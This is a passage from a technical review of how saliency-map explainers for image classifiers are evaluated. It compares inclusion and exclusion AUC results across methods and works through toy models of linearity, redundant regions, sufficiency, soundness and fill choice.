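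| Explainer | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Difference | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
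| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.02 to either side of each score. They don't include variation from retraining the classifier or evaluation model, since the team used only one of each per collection.

On CIFAR-10, KernelSHAP-S has the best Inclusion AUC, 0.86 against 0.78 for FastSHAP. FastSHAP has the best Exclusion AUC by a larger margin, 0.42 against 0.54. An evaluator who reported only one score could therefore name either method as the best. Jethani and colleagues prefer FastSHAP because it does well on both scores. It also has the largest difference between the two scores on both image collections.

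The disagreement is odd because both methods try to estimate the Shapley values of the same surrogate model. Exact estimates would give identical maps and scores, so at least one method must be substantially inaccurate, but the scores can't identify which. Jethani and colleagues found the high Inclusion AUC of KernelSHAP-S surprising because its maps look noisy. The score may be high because scattered squares convey the overall content of an image well.

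The two versions of KernelSHAP differ only in how they hide squares. Switching from zeros to the surrogate raises the difference from 0.14 to 0.32 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.09 to 0.21 on Imagenette. This may be because the surrogate gives a more sensible estimate of how a missing square affects the prediction. But the evaluation model was trained in nearly the same way as the surrogate, so KernelSHAP-S and FastSHAP may also benefit from having used a model very similar to the one that scores them. The results in the table can't distinguish between these explanations; that would require scoring the same maps with a different fill.

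Grad-CAM did much better on exclusion than on inclusion. On Imagenette, its Exclusion AUC was 0.52, similar to FastSHAP's 0.51, and the intervals overlapped. With log-odds as the output, Grad-CAM scored slightly better than FastSHAP (7.77 against 7.98), though the intervals again overlapped. However, Grad-CAM's Inclusion AUC was only 0.74.

The differences between SmoothGrad's two scores are 0.02 and 0.01, barely better than the zero expected from a random ranking of squares. The intervals for the two scores touch on CIFAR-10 and overlap on Imagenette. This result may not hold for SmoothGrad in general, because Jethani and colleagues ran the gradient-based explainers with a software package's default settings and then summed their values over each square.

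A ranking could also have a difference near zero if it beats chance on one score and falls short of chance by the same amount on the other. Jethani and colleagues did not score a random ranking, so the chance level is unknown. If it were 0.75 on CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients would be worse than chance at inclusion (0.74) and much better than chance at exclusion (0.55).

### Training an explainer on the score

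Schinagl and colleagues trained an explainer, AHA, to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores. This is difficult because the scores depend on how a map ranks regions, and a ranking has no useful gradient for training a network. A small change to one value in a map either leaves the order unchanged or abruptly swaps two regions.

They therefore use a soft ranking during training. Each rank $j$ has a target value $p_j$, and the targets are evenly spaced from high to low. For a region with map value $a_i$, the match with rank $j$ is

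$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2$$

The method adds random noise to these numbers and converts them into a table of fractions in which every row and column sums to one. For example, a region might be ranked 70% first and 30% second. Adding up each region's fractions for the top $k$ ranks gives a partly transparent mask that changes smoothly with the map. Training minimises the deletion score minus the insertion score, plus a small penalty for isolated peaks.

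Schinagl and colleagues expected an explainer trained on single pixels to find high-frequency patterns that exploit a network's weaknesses, as Fong and Vedaldi's search had done, so they rank squares during training and randomly vary the size and position of the grid. Optionally, AHA takes three more training steps on the image it is about to explain.

The tests of AHA used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and a recent convolutional network, ConvNeXt Small, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. TIS makes its maps by removing sets of patches. For each image, MDA searches for the order of patches that scores best on the evaluation metrics.

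| Explainer | ViT deletion | ViT insertion | ViT difference | ConvNeXt deletion | ConvNeXt insertion | ConvNeXt difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 0.275 | 0.627 | 0.352 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | – | – | – |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | – | – | – |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | – | – | – |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.174 | 0.591 | 0.417 |
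| AHA, refined | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.158 | 0.608 | 0.450 |

Training on the score helps, but less than one might expect. Without refinement, AHA scores worse than TIS on insertion and on the difference. On ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score even after AHA's refinement. These gaps are too large to come from the choice of photographs, because with 50,000 images the standard error of an insertion or deletion score is at most about 0.002. A second training run might give AHA somewhat different scores.

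The objection to AHA's advantage is that optimising insertion and deletion scores also exploits whatever raises them besides faithfulness. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are proxies and depend on the fill. Their appendix repeats the comparison with other tests, which helps show how much of the advantage depends on the choice of test. It first uses MDA's own protocol on 5,000 images that the classifier labels confidently, with a blurred start for insertion and black for deletion. It then scores the maps on the same images with ROAD, which fills each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours.

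| Explainer | Difference, 50,000 images, three fills | Difference, 5,000 images, MDA's protocol | Difference, same 5,000 images, ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.716 | 0.555 |

MDA beats TIS under its own protocol but loses to it under the other two. On the same photographs, AHA leads TIS by 0.151 in the middle column and by 0.012 in the last. The scales differ slightly, but most of the lead is gone. AHA's maps still score slightly higher under a fill that AHA wasn't designed around, so they don't merely exploit one kind of artefact. However, the size of AHA's lead in the middle column is a poor measure of how much better its maps are.

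Schinagl and colleagues also tested an explainer on a classifier it was not trained for. An AHA trained for ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches, scored 0.650 on ViT-B/16, against 0.715 for the AHA trained for that network. It still beat MDA, which scored 0.624 with maps optimised for ViT-B/16 itself. They attribute this to accurate classifiers relying on similar evidence, namely the object. That seems plausible for ImageNet, but it also means that an explainer can score well by finding objects, without learning anything specific to the classifier.

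Such an explainer fails when the classifier does something unusual. In another test, the team retrained a ViT-B/16 on data in which every image of sunglasses contained a small white circle. The retrained network reached 100% accuracy on sunglasses with the circle. The AHA trained for the original network highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses, and its highlighting shifted towards the circle only when the team refined it against the retrained network.

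### Looking for the smallest sufficient region

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, take a related approach with an explainer called SEAMS. For each image, it searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the classifier's output. Simplified slightly, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda\alpha$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve, such as the probability of a class, and $x$ is the original image. In $\tilde{x}$, a mixture of heavy blur and a distorted copy of the photograph replaces everything outside the chosen pixels. The number $\alpha$ is the budget of visible pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the price of a larger budget. This is close to what Inclusion AUC rewards.

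Their main test is called "deletion" but removes the least relevant pixels first, so by the reversal identity it is an inclusion test. It stops when 90% of the pixels are gone, which makes 90 the highest possible score. SEAMS scored 68.1 on ViT-B/16 and 71.6 on DeiT-III-B/16, a transformer of the same size, while the best rivals scored 61.9 and 65.3. In a separate insertion test with the same fill, SEAMS scored 64.9 (95% interval 63.4 to 66.3) and 66.3 (64.5 to 67.8), again ahead of every rival. The two tests use nearly the same partly hidden images in opposite order, so the second adds little independent support. The interval widths suggest a sample of roughly 400 images.

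SEAMS does much worse when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The ROAD results for ViT-B/16 allow the two removal orders to be compared using the same fill. Like SEAMS, iGOS++ optimises a mask for each image, while LeGrad uses gradients of the transformer's attention maps.

| Explainer | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Difference |
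|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 80.2 | 39.7 | 40.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.1 | 51.2 | 31.9 |
| iGOS++ | 76.2 | 27.4 | 48.8 |
| LeGrad | 71.3 | 23.2 | 48.1 |

Subtracting one score from the other puts SEAMS behind both iGOS++ and LeGrad. An example from Trędowicz and colleagues helps explain the pattern. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark only one or a few, because those are enough for the classifier. When they are removed, the classifier still makes the same prediction from the remaining strawberries. The map therefore does poorly on Exclusion AUC, even though it shows what SEAMS was designed to find, a region sufficient for the prediction.

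On 100 images, going from 50 to 500 optimisation steps raised the main inclusion score from 64.9 to 68.3. But with only the top 10% of pixels kept and the rest filled in by ROAD, the class probability fell from 79.6% to 73.1%. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the fall to the mask becoming sparser, so that it ranks fewer pixels.

### Finding the cause of a win

New explainers often change several things at once, so it's hard to tell from a better score which change mattered. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) examined a family of such methods, which replace the straight path of Integrated Gradients with a curved one produced by an image generator. Their rationale is that darkened copies of a photograph are unrealistic. They also change the starting image, which is usually black in Integrated Gradients, typically to noise that the generator associates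 with the photograph.

The mathematics gives some reason to doubt that the curve matters. For any path from $x_0$ to $x_1$, the pixel values $\Phi_i$ add up to the same total:

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = f_c(x_1) - f_c(x_0)$$

Here $f_c$ is the logit of the class. With the endpoints fixed, the choice of curve affects only how credit is divided among the pixels. If the logit were a sum of separate functions of each pixel, the choice of curve wouldn't affect the credit at all.

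Kavak and Wachinger changed one component at a time, using three datasets, two classifiers and two generators. Straightening the path between the same endpoints matched or improved the results. Starting each photograph's path from a noise image meant for another photograph improved the deletion score in every setting. A straight line from plain random noise, without a generator, matched or beat both generative versions. Averaging over 16 such lines did better still, and this method ranked first of 15 on seven of nine metrics.

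Kavak and Wachinger discuss DiffIG, a method that steers its paths with a reward model fitted to the metric later used to test it. They point out that, in DiffIG's own published experiments, the method keeps 96–99% of its best score without the steering. Optimising for the score therefore seems to have contributed very little, and the gain appears to come from averaging over many paths.

### Random, central and edge-based rankings

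A table of scores shows only that, for the images, network and fill tested, removing regions in one order changed the output more, on average, than removing them in another. Concluding that the highlighted regions drove the prediction requires ruling out simpler reasons for the result. Comparing sophisticated explainers with one another can't do that, since they may share the same advantage, so the comparison has to include rankings made without any information about the classifier.

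Trędowicz and colleagues ran two controls, random pixels and a box at the centre, on 100 images that two networks both classified correctly. They kept 10% of the pixels, filled in the rest with ROAD and recorded the probability of the class. They also scored each network's maps on the other network.

| Pixels kept | Probability on ViT-S/16 | Probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS, map made for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
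| SEAMS, map made for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Integrated Gradients, map made for ViT-S/16 | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Integrated Gradients, map made for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Random pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Box at the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

The probabilities vary widely between images, so each average has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points, but random pixels still clearly beat Integrated Gradients on ViT-S/16. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that ROAD can rebuild most of a picture from pixels scattered evenly across it. A central box scores very low partly because it leaves a large gap that ROAD can't fill. On ViT-S/16, SEAMS beats Integrated Gradients by 30 points but random pixels by only 7, so its lead would have looked decisive in a table without the random row.

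On ViT-S/16, the SEAMS map made for ConvNeXt-Tiny does about as well as the one made for ViT-S/16 itself. For Integrated Gradients, the ConvNeXt-Tiny map does better. The paper also reports that the SEAMS maps for the two networks share only about 13% of their combined area, and Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on different evidence. The ViT-S/16 scores suggest instead that a photograph may contain many small sets of pixels that are each enough for either network to classify it, and that the search finds a different set for each network.

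A random ranking serves as a control by giving the chance level for the network and the fill, but its scattered pixels can make the comparison unfairly easy or hard for an explainer that marks compact areas. Random blobs of a similar size would be a closer match. Another control ranks regions by their distance from the centre, which tests whether a map benefits merely because the subject is in the middle, as can happen in the pointing game. An edge detector, also used as a control, marks outlines and texture without using the classifier. Outlines often belong to the object, so removing them may lower the prediction even if the map reflects nothing about the network.

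SEAMS maps look rather like outlines, so Trędowicz and colleagues tested whether they depend on what the network has learned. They replaced all the network's weights with random ones and made new maps for 100 images. The correlation with the original maps was only 0.28, so the maps do depend on what the network has learned. The test doesn't measure how well a plain edge map would score, which would need its own row in the table. The main results tables for RISE, FastSHAP and AHA have no rows for random, central or edge-based rankings, although an evaluator can produce all three without running an explainer.

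## What the mathematics says about the two areas

SEAMS did well on inclusion and badly on exclusion, and KernelSHAP-S and FastSHAP each beat the other on one of the two scores on CIFAR-10. The two scores can disagree like this even if the network responds sensibly to every partly hidden image. Toy models with two or three regions show why, since they are small enough to list the output for every set of visible regions and compare every possible ranking of the regions.

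### Averages over nested sets

As before, let $v(S)$ be the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible, $N$ the set of all $n$ regions and $T_k$ the $k$ highest-ranked ones. The trapezoid rule then gives

$$\text{Inclusion AUC} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} a_k\, v(T_k), \qquad \text{Exclusion AUC} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} a_k\, v(N \setminus T_k)$$

The weights $a_0$ and $a_n$ are $1/(2n)$, and every other weight $a_k$ is $1/n$. The weights add up to one, so the Inclusion AUC is the expected output when an evaluator picks step $k$ with probability $a_k$ and shows the top-ranked regions up to that step. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, also define the insertion score as an expected output, but with equal weights for every size from one region upwards. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating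 Explanation Faithfulness*, use the trapezoid weights.

Because the area is an average over steps, an evaluator can estimate it from a sample of them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) proves a bound on the error. If the output is a probability and the image has 50,176 pixels, 1,000 randomly chosen steps give an area within 0.05 of the full average at least 98% of the time.

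The formulas use only the order in which the saliency map ranks the squares, which fixes the sets $T_k$. These sets are nested, meaning that each contains the one before it. For a 14 by 14 grid, the two curves together use only 392 of the roughly $10^{59}$ possible sets. For example, neither curve includes the network's prediction from the squares ranked first and third alone.

Møller and colleagues show that the ranking with the highest Inclusion AUC also identifies the best set of every size if the best sets are nested, meaning that the best pair contains the best single region, the best triple contains the best pair, and so on. Otherwise, no ranking can be best at every step, and the one with the highest area is a compromise. They extend the result to their deletion score, but that score removes the least important features first. By the reversal identity, it is an inclusion score in another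 form, and the result does not carry over to Exclusion AUC.

### The linear model

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum, suppose region $i$ has a single value $x_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the fill changes its value to $b_i$. Showing the region instead of the fill then changes the output by

$$c_i = w_i(x_i - b_i)$$

whatever else is visible. This is the region's contribution, and $v(S)$ is $v(\varnothing)$ plus the contributions of the regions in $S$.

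The region at rank $j$ is visible from step $j$ onwards during inclusion, and up to step $j-1$ during exclusion. Adding up the weights for those steps gives

$$\text{Inclusion AUC} = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{n-j+\tfrac12}{n}\, c_{(j)}, \qquad \text{Exclusion AUC} = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{j-\tfrac12}{n}\, c_{(j)}$$

where $c_{(j)}$ is the contribution of the region at rank $j$. The inclusion formula multiplies early ranks by the largest numbers, so the area is greatest when the largest contributions come first. The exclusion formula multiplies early ranks by the smallest numbers, so the same order makes that area as small as possible. Descending contribution is therefore the best order for both scores.

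Adding the two formulas gives

$$\text{Inclusion AUC} + \text{Exclusion AUC} = v(\varnothing) + v(N)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the ranking. For a linear model, a map that gains 0.1 on inclusion must therefore also improve by 0.1 on exclusion, so the second score adds no information. If one map scores better on inclusion and another on exclusion, with the same network, fill and images, the regions must interact.

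The best order also depends on the fill. One example is a model with no constant term and two regions, which have weights 2 and 1 and values 0.5 and 0.8.

| | Fill 0 | Fill 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of region 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of region 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Order 1, 2: inclusion and exclusion | 0.95 and 0.85 | 1.45 and 1.55 |
| Order 2, 1: inclusion and exclusion | 0.85 and 0.95 | 1.55 and 1.45 |

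The two columns use the same model and image, but the map that scores better in one scores worse in the other. With a fill of 0.4, the map that starts with region 1 does worse than a random ranking. Region 1 has the larger weight, but replacing its value of 0.5 with 0.4 hardly changes it. Both results are correct because a region's contribution is always measured relative to the fill, so we can't say which region matters more without specifying the fill.

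### Which explainers are optimal?

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, used linear models to find out which explainers get the best possible insertion and deletion scores. Most of the explainers reduce to simple formulas in this setting:

| Explainer | Value for region $i$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | $w_i$ |
| Gradient times input, occlusion with zeros, Integrated Gradients from zero | $w_i x_i$ |
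| RISE | $\tfrac12 w_i x_i$ plus a constant shared by all regions |

Picard and colleagues print half of $w_i x_i$ for Integrated Gradients, a slip that leaves the order unchanged.

Their first proposition states that, with a fill of zero, gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and RISE all minimise the deletion score. This is correct, because a region's contribution under zero fill is $w_i x_i$ and all four explainers rank regions by it. The multipliers in the printed proof count the steps at which a region is missing when they should count the steps at which it is visible, but the conclusion still holds.

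The other proposition uses noise instead of zeros. The evaluator "removes" a pixel by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it, and Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal. But the noise averages ½, so the average fill is $x_i + \tfrac12$ and the average contribution is $-\tfrac12 w_i$. Ranking pixels from highest to lowest contribution therefore ranks them from lowest to highest weight, the reverse of the gradient's order.

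Two regions with weights 2 and 1 are enough to check this. Disturbing the region with weight 2 first raises the output by 1.0 on average, and disturbing both raises it by 1.5. Disturbing the region with weight 1 first raises the output by only 0.5, and the total for both is still 1.5. Starting with weight 1 therefore gives the lower deletion score, so the gradient's order, which starts with weight 2, is the worse one. The proposition would hold if the noise averaged −½. If it averaged zero, every ranking would get the same expected score. A corollary extends both propositions to insertion. It is correct that one order is best for both scores, but wrong about which explainers give that order for the noise fill.

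Picard and colleagues' wider argument, that the choice of fill determines which explainers can score best, still holds after the correction. The best order depends on $w_i x_i$ under zero fill, but only on the weights under added noise. They also found that the fill matters in experiments on image classifiers. The formula for $c_i$ suggests a general rule that an explainer's reference should match the fill. Integrated Gradients with reference value $r_i$ gives region $i$ the value $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is optimal if $r_i$ equals the fill. Covert and colleagues found a similar advantage on handwritten digits, where maps made with zeros did best when the test used zeros, and maps made with a surrogate model did best when the test used the surrogate.

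All of these results are for signed values. They do not extend to maps that use absolute values, like the ones Kakati and Puhan ranked, which Picard and colleagues do not cover. Suppose three regions contribute 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and the output is zero when all are hidden. Ranking by signed value puts the negative region last and gives an Inclusion AUC of 0.40 and an Exclusion AUC of −0.20. Ranking by absolute value puts it second, and the scores worsen to 0.23 and −0.03. The absolute-value map does worse even if it correctly identifies the regions with the largest effects, because both scores are better when evidence against the class is ranked last.

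### When two regions carry the same evidence

Trędowicz and colleagues described a basket of strawberries in which one strawberry was enough for the classifier. A simplified version has two strawberries, A and B, and a basket, C. Showing one or both strawberries adds 0.6 to the output, and showing the basket adds 0.4. The output is therefore 1 with everything visible and 0 with everything hidden.

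Swapping A and B makes no difference, so three rows cover all six rankings:

| Order | Inclusion curve | Inclusion AUC | Exclusion curve | Exclusion AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 0, 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.700 | 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.700 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0, 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.633 | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.567 | 0.067 |
| A, B, C | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.567 | 1, 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.633 | −0.067 |

The order A, C, B has the best Inclusion AUC and the worst Exclusion AUC. Showing one strawberry and then the basket restores the full output in two steps, but hiding that strawberry first does not lower the output, because the other one is still visible. The order C, A, B has the best Exclusion AUC, because the basket is the only region whose removal lowers the output immediately.

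A random ranking has an expected score of 0.633 on both measures. The ranking C, A, B is therefore no better than chance on inclusion alone. The ranking A, C, B has the best possible inclusion score, but it is no better than chance on the difference between the two scores.

Exclusion also has no ranking that is best at every step. If the evaluator hides one region, the best choice is C, which leaves 0.6. If the evaluator hides two, the best choice is A and B, which leaves 0.4. The best pair doesn't include C, so no ranking can be best at both steps.

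Covert and colleagues list the properties that define the Shapley value, and we can use them to calculate it here without going through the subsets. The basket always adds 0.4, so its value is 0.4. The strawberries are interchangeable, so their values are equal, and all three values add up to 1. The Shapley values are therefore 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which give the order C, A, B.

This order has the largest difference between the two scores, and with three regions that is no accident. For any order $a, b, c$,

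$$\text{Inclusion AUC} - \text{Exclusion AUC} = \frac{v(a) + v(ab) - v(bc) - v(c)}{3} = \frac{2}{3}\,(\phi_a - \phi_c)$$

where $\phi$ is the Shapley value. Putting the highest value first and the lowest last is always best. With four or more regions the link is looser, and another order can beat the Shapley order. Covert and colleagues found that Shapley values usually did best in their digit experiments, and attribute this to insertion and deletion checking sets of every size, as the Shapley value does. That seems right as a tendency, but it doesn't make the Shapley order optimal for either score taken separately.

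An explainer that gives interchangeable regions the same value cannot produce the order A, C, B, because A and B end up next to each other in the ranking. Occlusion gives each strawberry zero, because hiding one changes nothing, and ranks the basket first. Showing each region on its own gives A, B and C values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the resulting order A, B, C has the worst Inclusion AUC of all. Reaching 0.700 requires an explainer that arbitrarily gives one strawberry a high value and the other a low one, as SEAMS tends to do. A user who wants to know everything the classifier could have relied on may reasonably prefer a map with a lower score.

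The choice of output to record can also change the result. Suppose the classifier's top-1 class is "strawberry" whenever the original output is at least 0.5, and the evaluator records only whether "strawberry" is the top-1 class. The basket alone then scores 0, and one strawberry scores 1, the same as the whole picture. The order A, B, C has an Inclusion AUC of 0.833 and an Exclusion AUC of 0.500, and no other order does better on either score. With the original output, this order had the lowest difference.

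Redundancy also raises the sum of the two scores. In the linear model the sum is always $v(\varnothing) + v(N)$, which would be 1 here, but the three orders give sums of 1.40, 1.20 and 1.20 because a set of regions and its complement can each support the prediction. If the network needed both strawberries together, the interaction would lower the sum below 1. In the CIFAR-10 results of Jethani and colleagues, the sums range from 1.20 to 1.44. A linear model would give 1.1 if agreement were about 0.1 on a hidden image and 1.0 on a full one. Redundancy is a natural explanation for the difference, but top-1 agreement can also inflate the sum because it ignores smaller losses of support.

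### Sufficient regions and necessary regions

A region is sufficient for a prediction if showing it alone preserves the prediction, and necessary if hiding it alone changes the prediction. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests both properties for a single feature. The necessity test changes only that feature and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The sufficiency test holds the feature fixed, varies all the others and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

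With the 0.5 threshold, a single strawberry is sufficient but not necessary, and the basket is neither. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reviews work by Dabkowski and Gal, who named the corresponding targets the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. Here, either strawberry is a smallest sufficient region, and the smallest destroying region consists of both.

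The two areas average these properties over the top-ranked sets. Shanklin and colleagues give the standard definitions for a selected set $R$, which come from research on text classifiers:

$$\text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus R)$$

Sufficiency is a loss, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how necessary the set is, so higher is better. If we set $R = T_k$ and average over the steps with the trapezoid weights, sufficiency becomes $v(N)$ minus the Inclusion AUC, and comprehensiveness becomes $v(N)$ minus the Exclusion AUC.

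Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict even without exact copies like the strawberries. A proof by Shanklin and colleagues uses a model with four features. With the full output rescaled to 1, features 2 and 3 give 0.35 on their own, and removing them leaves 0.25. Features 3 and 4 give 0.30 on their own, and removing them leaves only 0.05. Sufficiency favours 2 and 3 because they give more on their own, while comprehensiveness favours 3 and 4 because removing them leaves less. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the conflict doesn't depend on features that count against the class.

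The Shapley value mixes sufficiency and necessity. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes it as the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of a random subset, and treats necessity as a separate measure. But the random subset may contain every other feature, and adding the last one then gains exactly what hiding it alone would lose, which is its necessity. This mixture helps explain why the Shapley order in the strawberry example did better on exclusion than on inclusion.

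Dabkowski and Gal's own explainer looks for both properties at once. In the simplified form that Covert and colleagues give, it chooses the set $S$ that maximises

$$v(S) - \gamma\, v(N \setminus S) - \lambda |S|$$

where $\gamma$ sets the importance of destroying the prediction and $\lambda$ the price of a larger set. Inclusion minus exclusion averages the same contrast over many set sizes, with $\gamma = 1$.

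### Evidence for the wrong label

Even a sufficient region may be weak evidence about what drove the prediction. Gupta and colleagues searched for masks that made a network assign the wrong label to ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The network gave one image a probability of at least 0.99 for "ship" and at most 0.00001 for "cat". The same bounds held for "bird" and "frog" on another image. Maps made for the wrong labels still reached Inclusion AUCs of about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog", compared with about 0.94 for "ship" and 0.90 for "bird".

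A partly masked image can produce the wrong label because the positions of the grey pixels form a pattern that the network responds to. Choosing which regions to show can also cause this, even in a linear model. If three regions contribute 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, the total is positive, but showing only the second region makes it negative. If the sign determines the label, that region alone produces the wrong one. An ordinary inclusion test doesn't penalise an explainer for this, because the test only uses a map of the predicted class.

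Gupta and colleagues borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove false ones. By analogy, an explainer should be able to justify a label that the network considers likely, and unable to justify one that it considers unlikely. Let $f$ be the probability of a label on the full image, and $g$ the Inclusion AUC, with grey fill, of the map made for that label. The scores are

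$$\text{completeness} = \min\left\{\frac{\max(g, \epsilon_1)}{f},\, 1\right\}, \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left\{\frac{\max(f, \epsilon_2)}{g},\, 1\right\}$$

with $\epsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.001$ to keep tiny probabilities from dominating. The evaluator makes a map for every label, takes the worst completeness and the worst soundness for each image, and averages each over the images. (Some papers on LRP and related methods use "completeness" for the different requirement that a map's values add up to the logit.)

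In one example, the network gave a photograph of a desk a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". For "desk", the explainer of Gupta and colleagues had an Inclusion AUC of 0.70 with light smoothing and 0.65 with heavier smoothing, so light smoothing would look better on an inclusion test. But the lightly smoothed map for "desktop computer" scored 0.29, more than twice the network's own probability, which gave a soundness of 0.44. Heavier smoothing lowered that map's score to 0.15 and raised soundness to 0.89, while completeness was still 0.97.

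Their explainer searches for a small mask that keeps the label's probability high when pixels from a random training image replace everything outside it. It normally builds the mask on a coarse grid and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. On 1,000 Imagenette images and a ResNet-50, the results included:

| Explainer | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion, grey fill | Completeness | Soundness |
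|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Blob at the centre | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| iGOS++ | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same, lighter smoothing | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The same, no coarse grid | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The two versions with the best insertion scores have the worst soundness in the table. Smoothing and the coarse grid slightly reduce completeness but make it much harder to justify wrong labels. Researchers previously defended both mainly because they made maps look more natural.

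Among the controls, a random ranking scores 0.45 on both deletion and insertion, as expected from the reversal identity when both use the same fill. A blob at the centre, which doesn't use the network, matches the default version of the new explainer on insertion. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to objects tending to be in the middle of the image. The default version also does worse than random on deletion. Its maps resemble the order A, C, B, highlighting regions that are sufficient but easy to replace.

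Gupta and colleagues also prove that limiting the shape of a map can help in a linear model. They shuffle the inputs at random and allow only maps that select an unbroken run of them. If the runs are long enough, given how far the input lies from the decision boundary, then with high probability some run supports the correct label and none supports the wrong one. A long run acts like a random sample of the contributions, so its total tends to have the same sign as the full total. This argument depends on the shuffling, and the pixels of real images are not shuffled. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so a compact patch can easily contain all the evidence for another label.

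An explainer can also easily achieve high soundness without searching for evidence for the wrong labels. The explainer of Phang and colleagues makes a map for the top label and returns it for every other label too. When Gupta and colleagues made their own explainer do this, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not fall. They suggest checking completeness separately on labels other than the top one that still have a probability of at least 0.01, where an explainer of this kind does badly.

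Even an accurate map can get a low soundness score. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the softmax may give "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 although the network has detected both animals. If a map for "dog" ranks the dog's pixels first, the cat stays hidden for most of the inclusion curve, and the probability of "dog" rises far above 0.1. The definition counts this rise as a failure of soundness, although the map has found the pixels the network uses to recognise dogs.

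## Experiments that change what replaces the removed pixels

In the two-region linear model, changing the fill from 0 to 0.4 reversed the ranking of the two maps. Several groups have run the equivalent experiment on real classifiers, changing only the fill. Exclusion rankings often change a great deal. Inclusion rankings can look much steadier, but that may be because of how a classifier handles strange images.

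### What each fill leaves behind

Every fill adds something to the image, and most also keep part of what was there.

| Fill | What goes into the gap | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another constant | One colour everywhere | Sharp edges and shapes that the classifier may recognise |
| Mean colour | The average colour of the dataset | The same edges, and little effect on regions that are already greyish |
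| Local mean | The average colour of the image or region | The rough layout of colours can survive |
| Noise | Random values | A texture that photographs rarely contain |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the original | Coarse shapes and colours survive |
| Shuffling | The removed pixels in a new order | Colours survive, and the texture looks unnatural |
| Inpainting | Plausible content based on the surroundings | The new content may restore the evidence |

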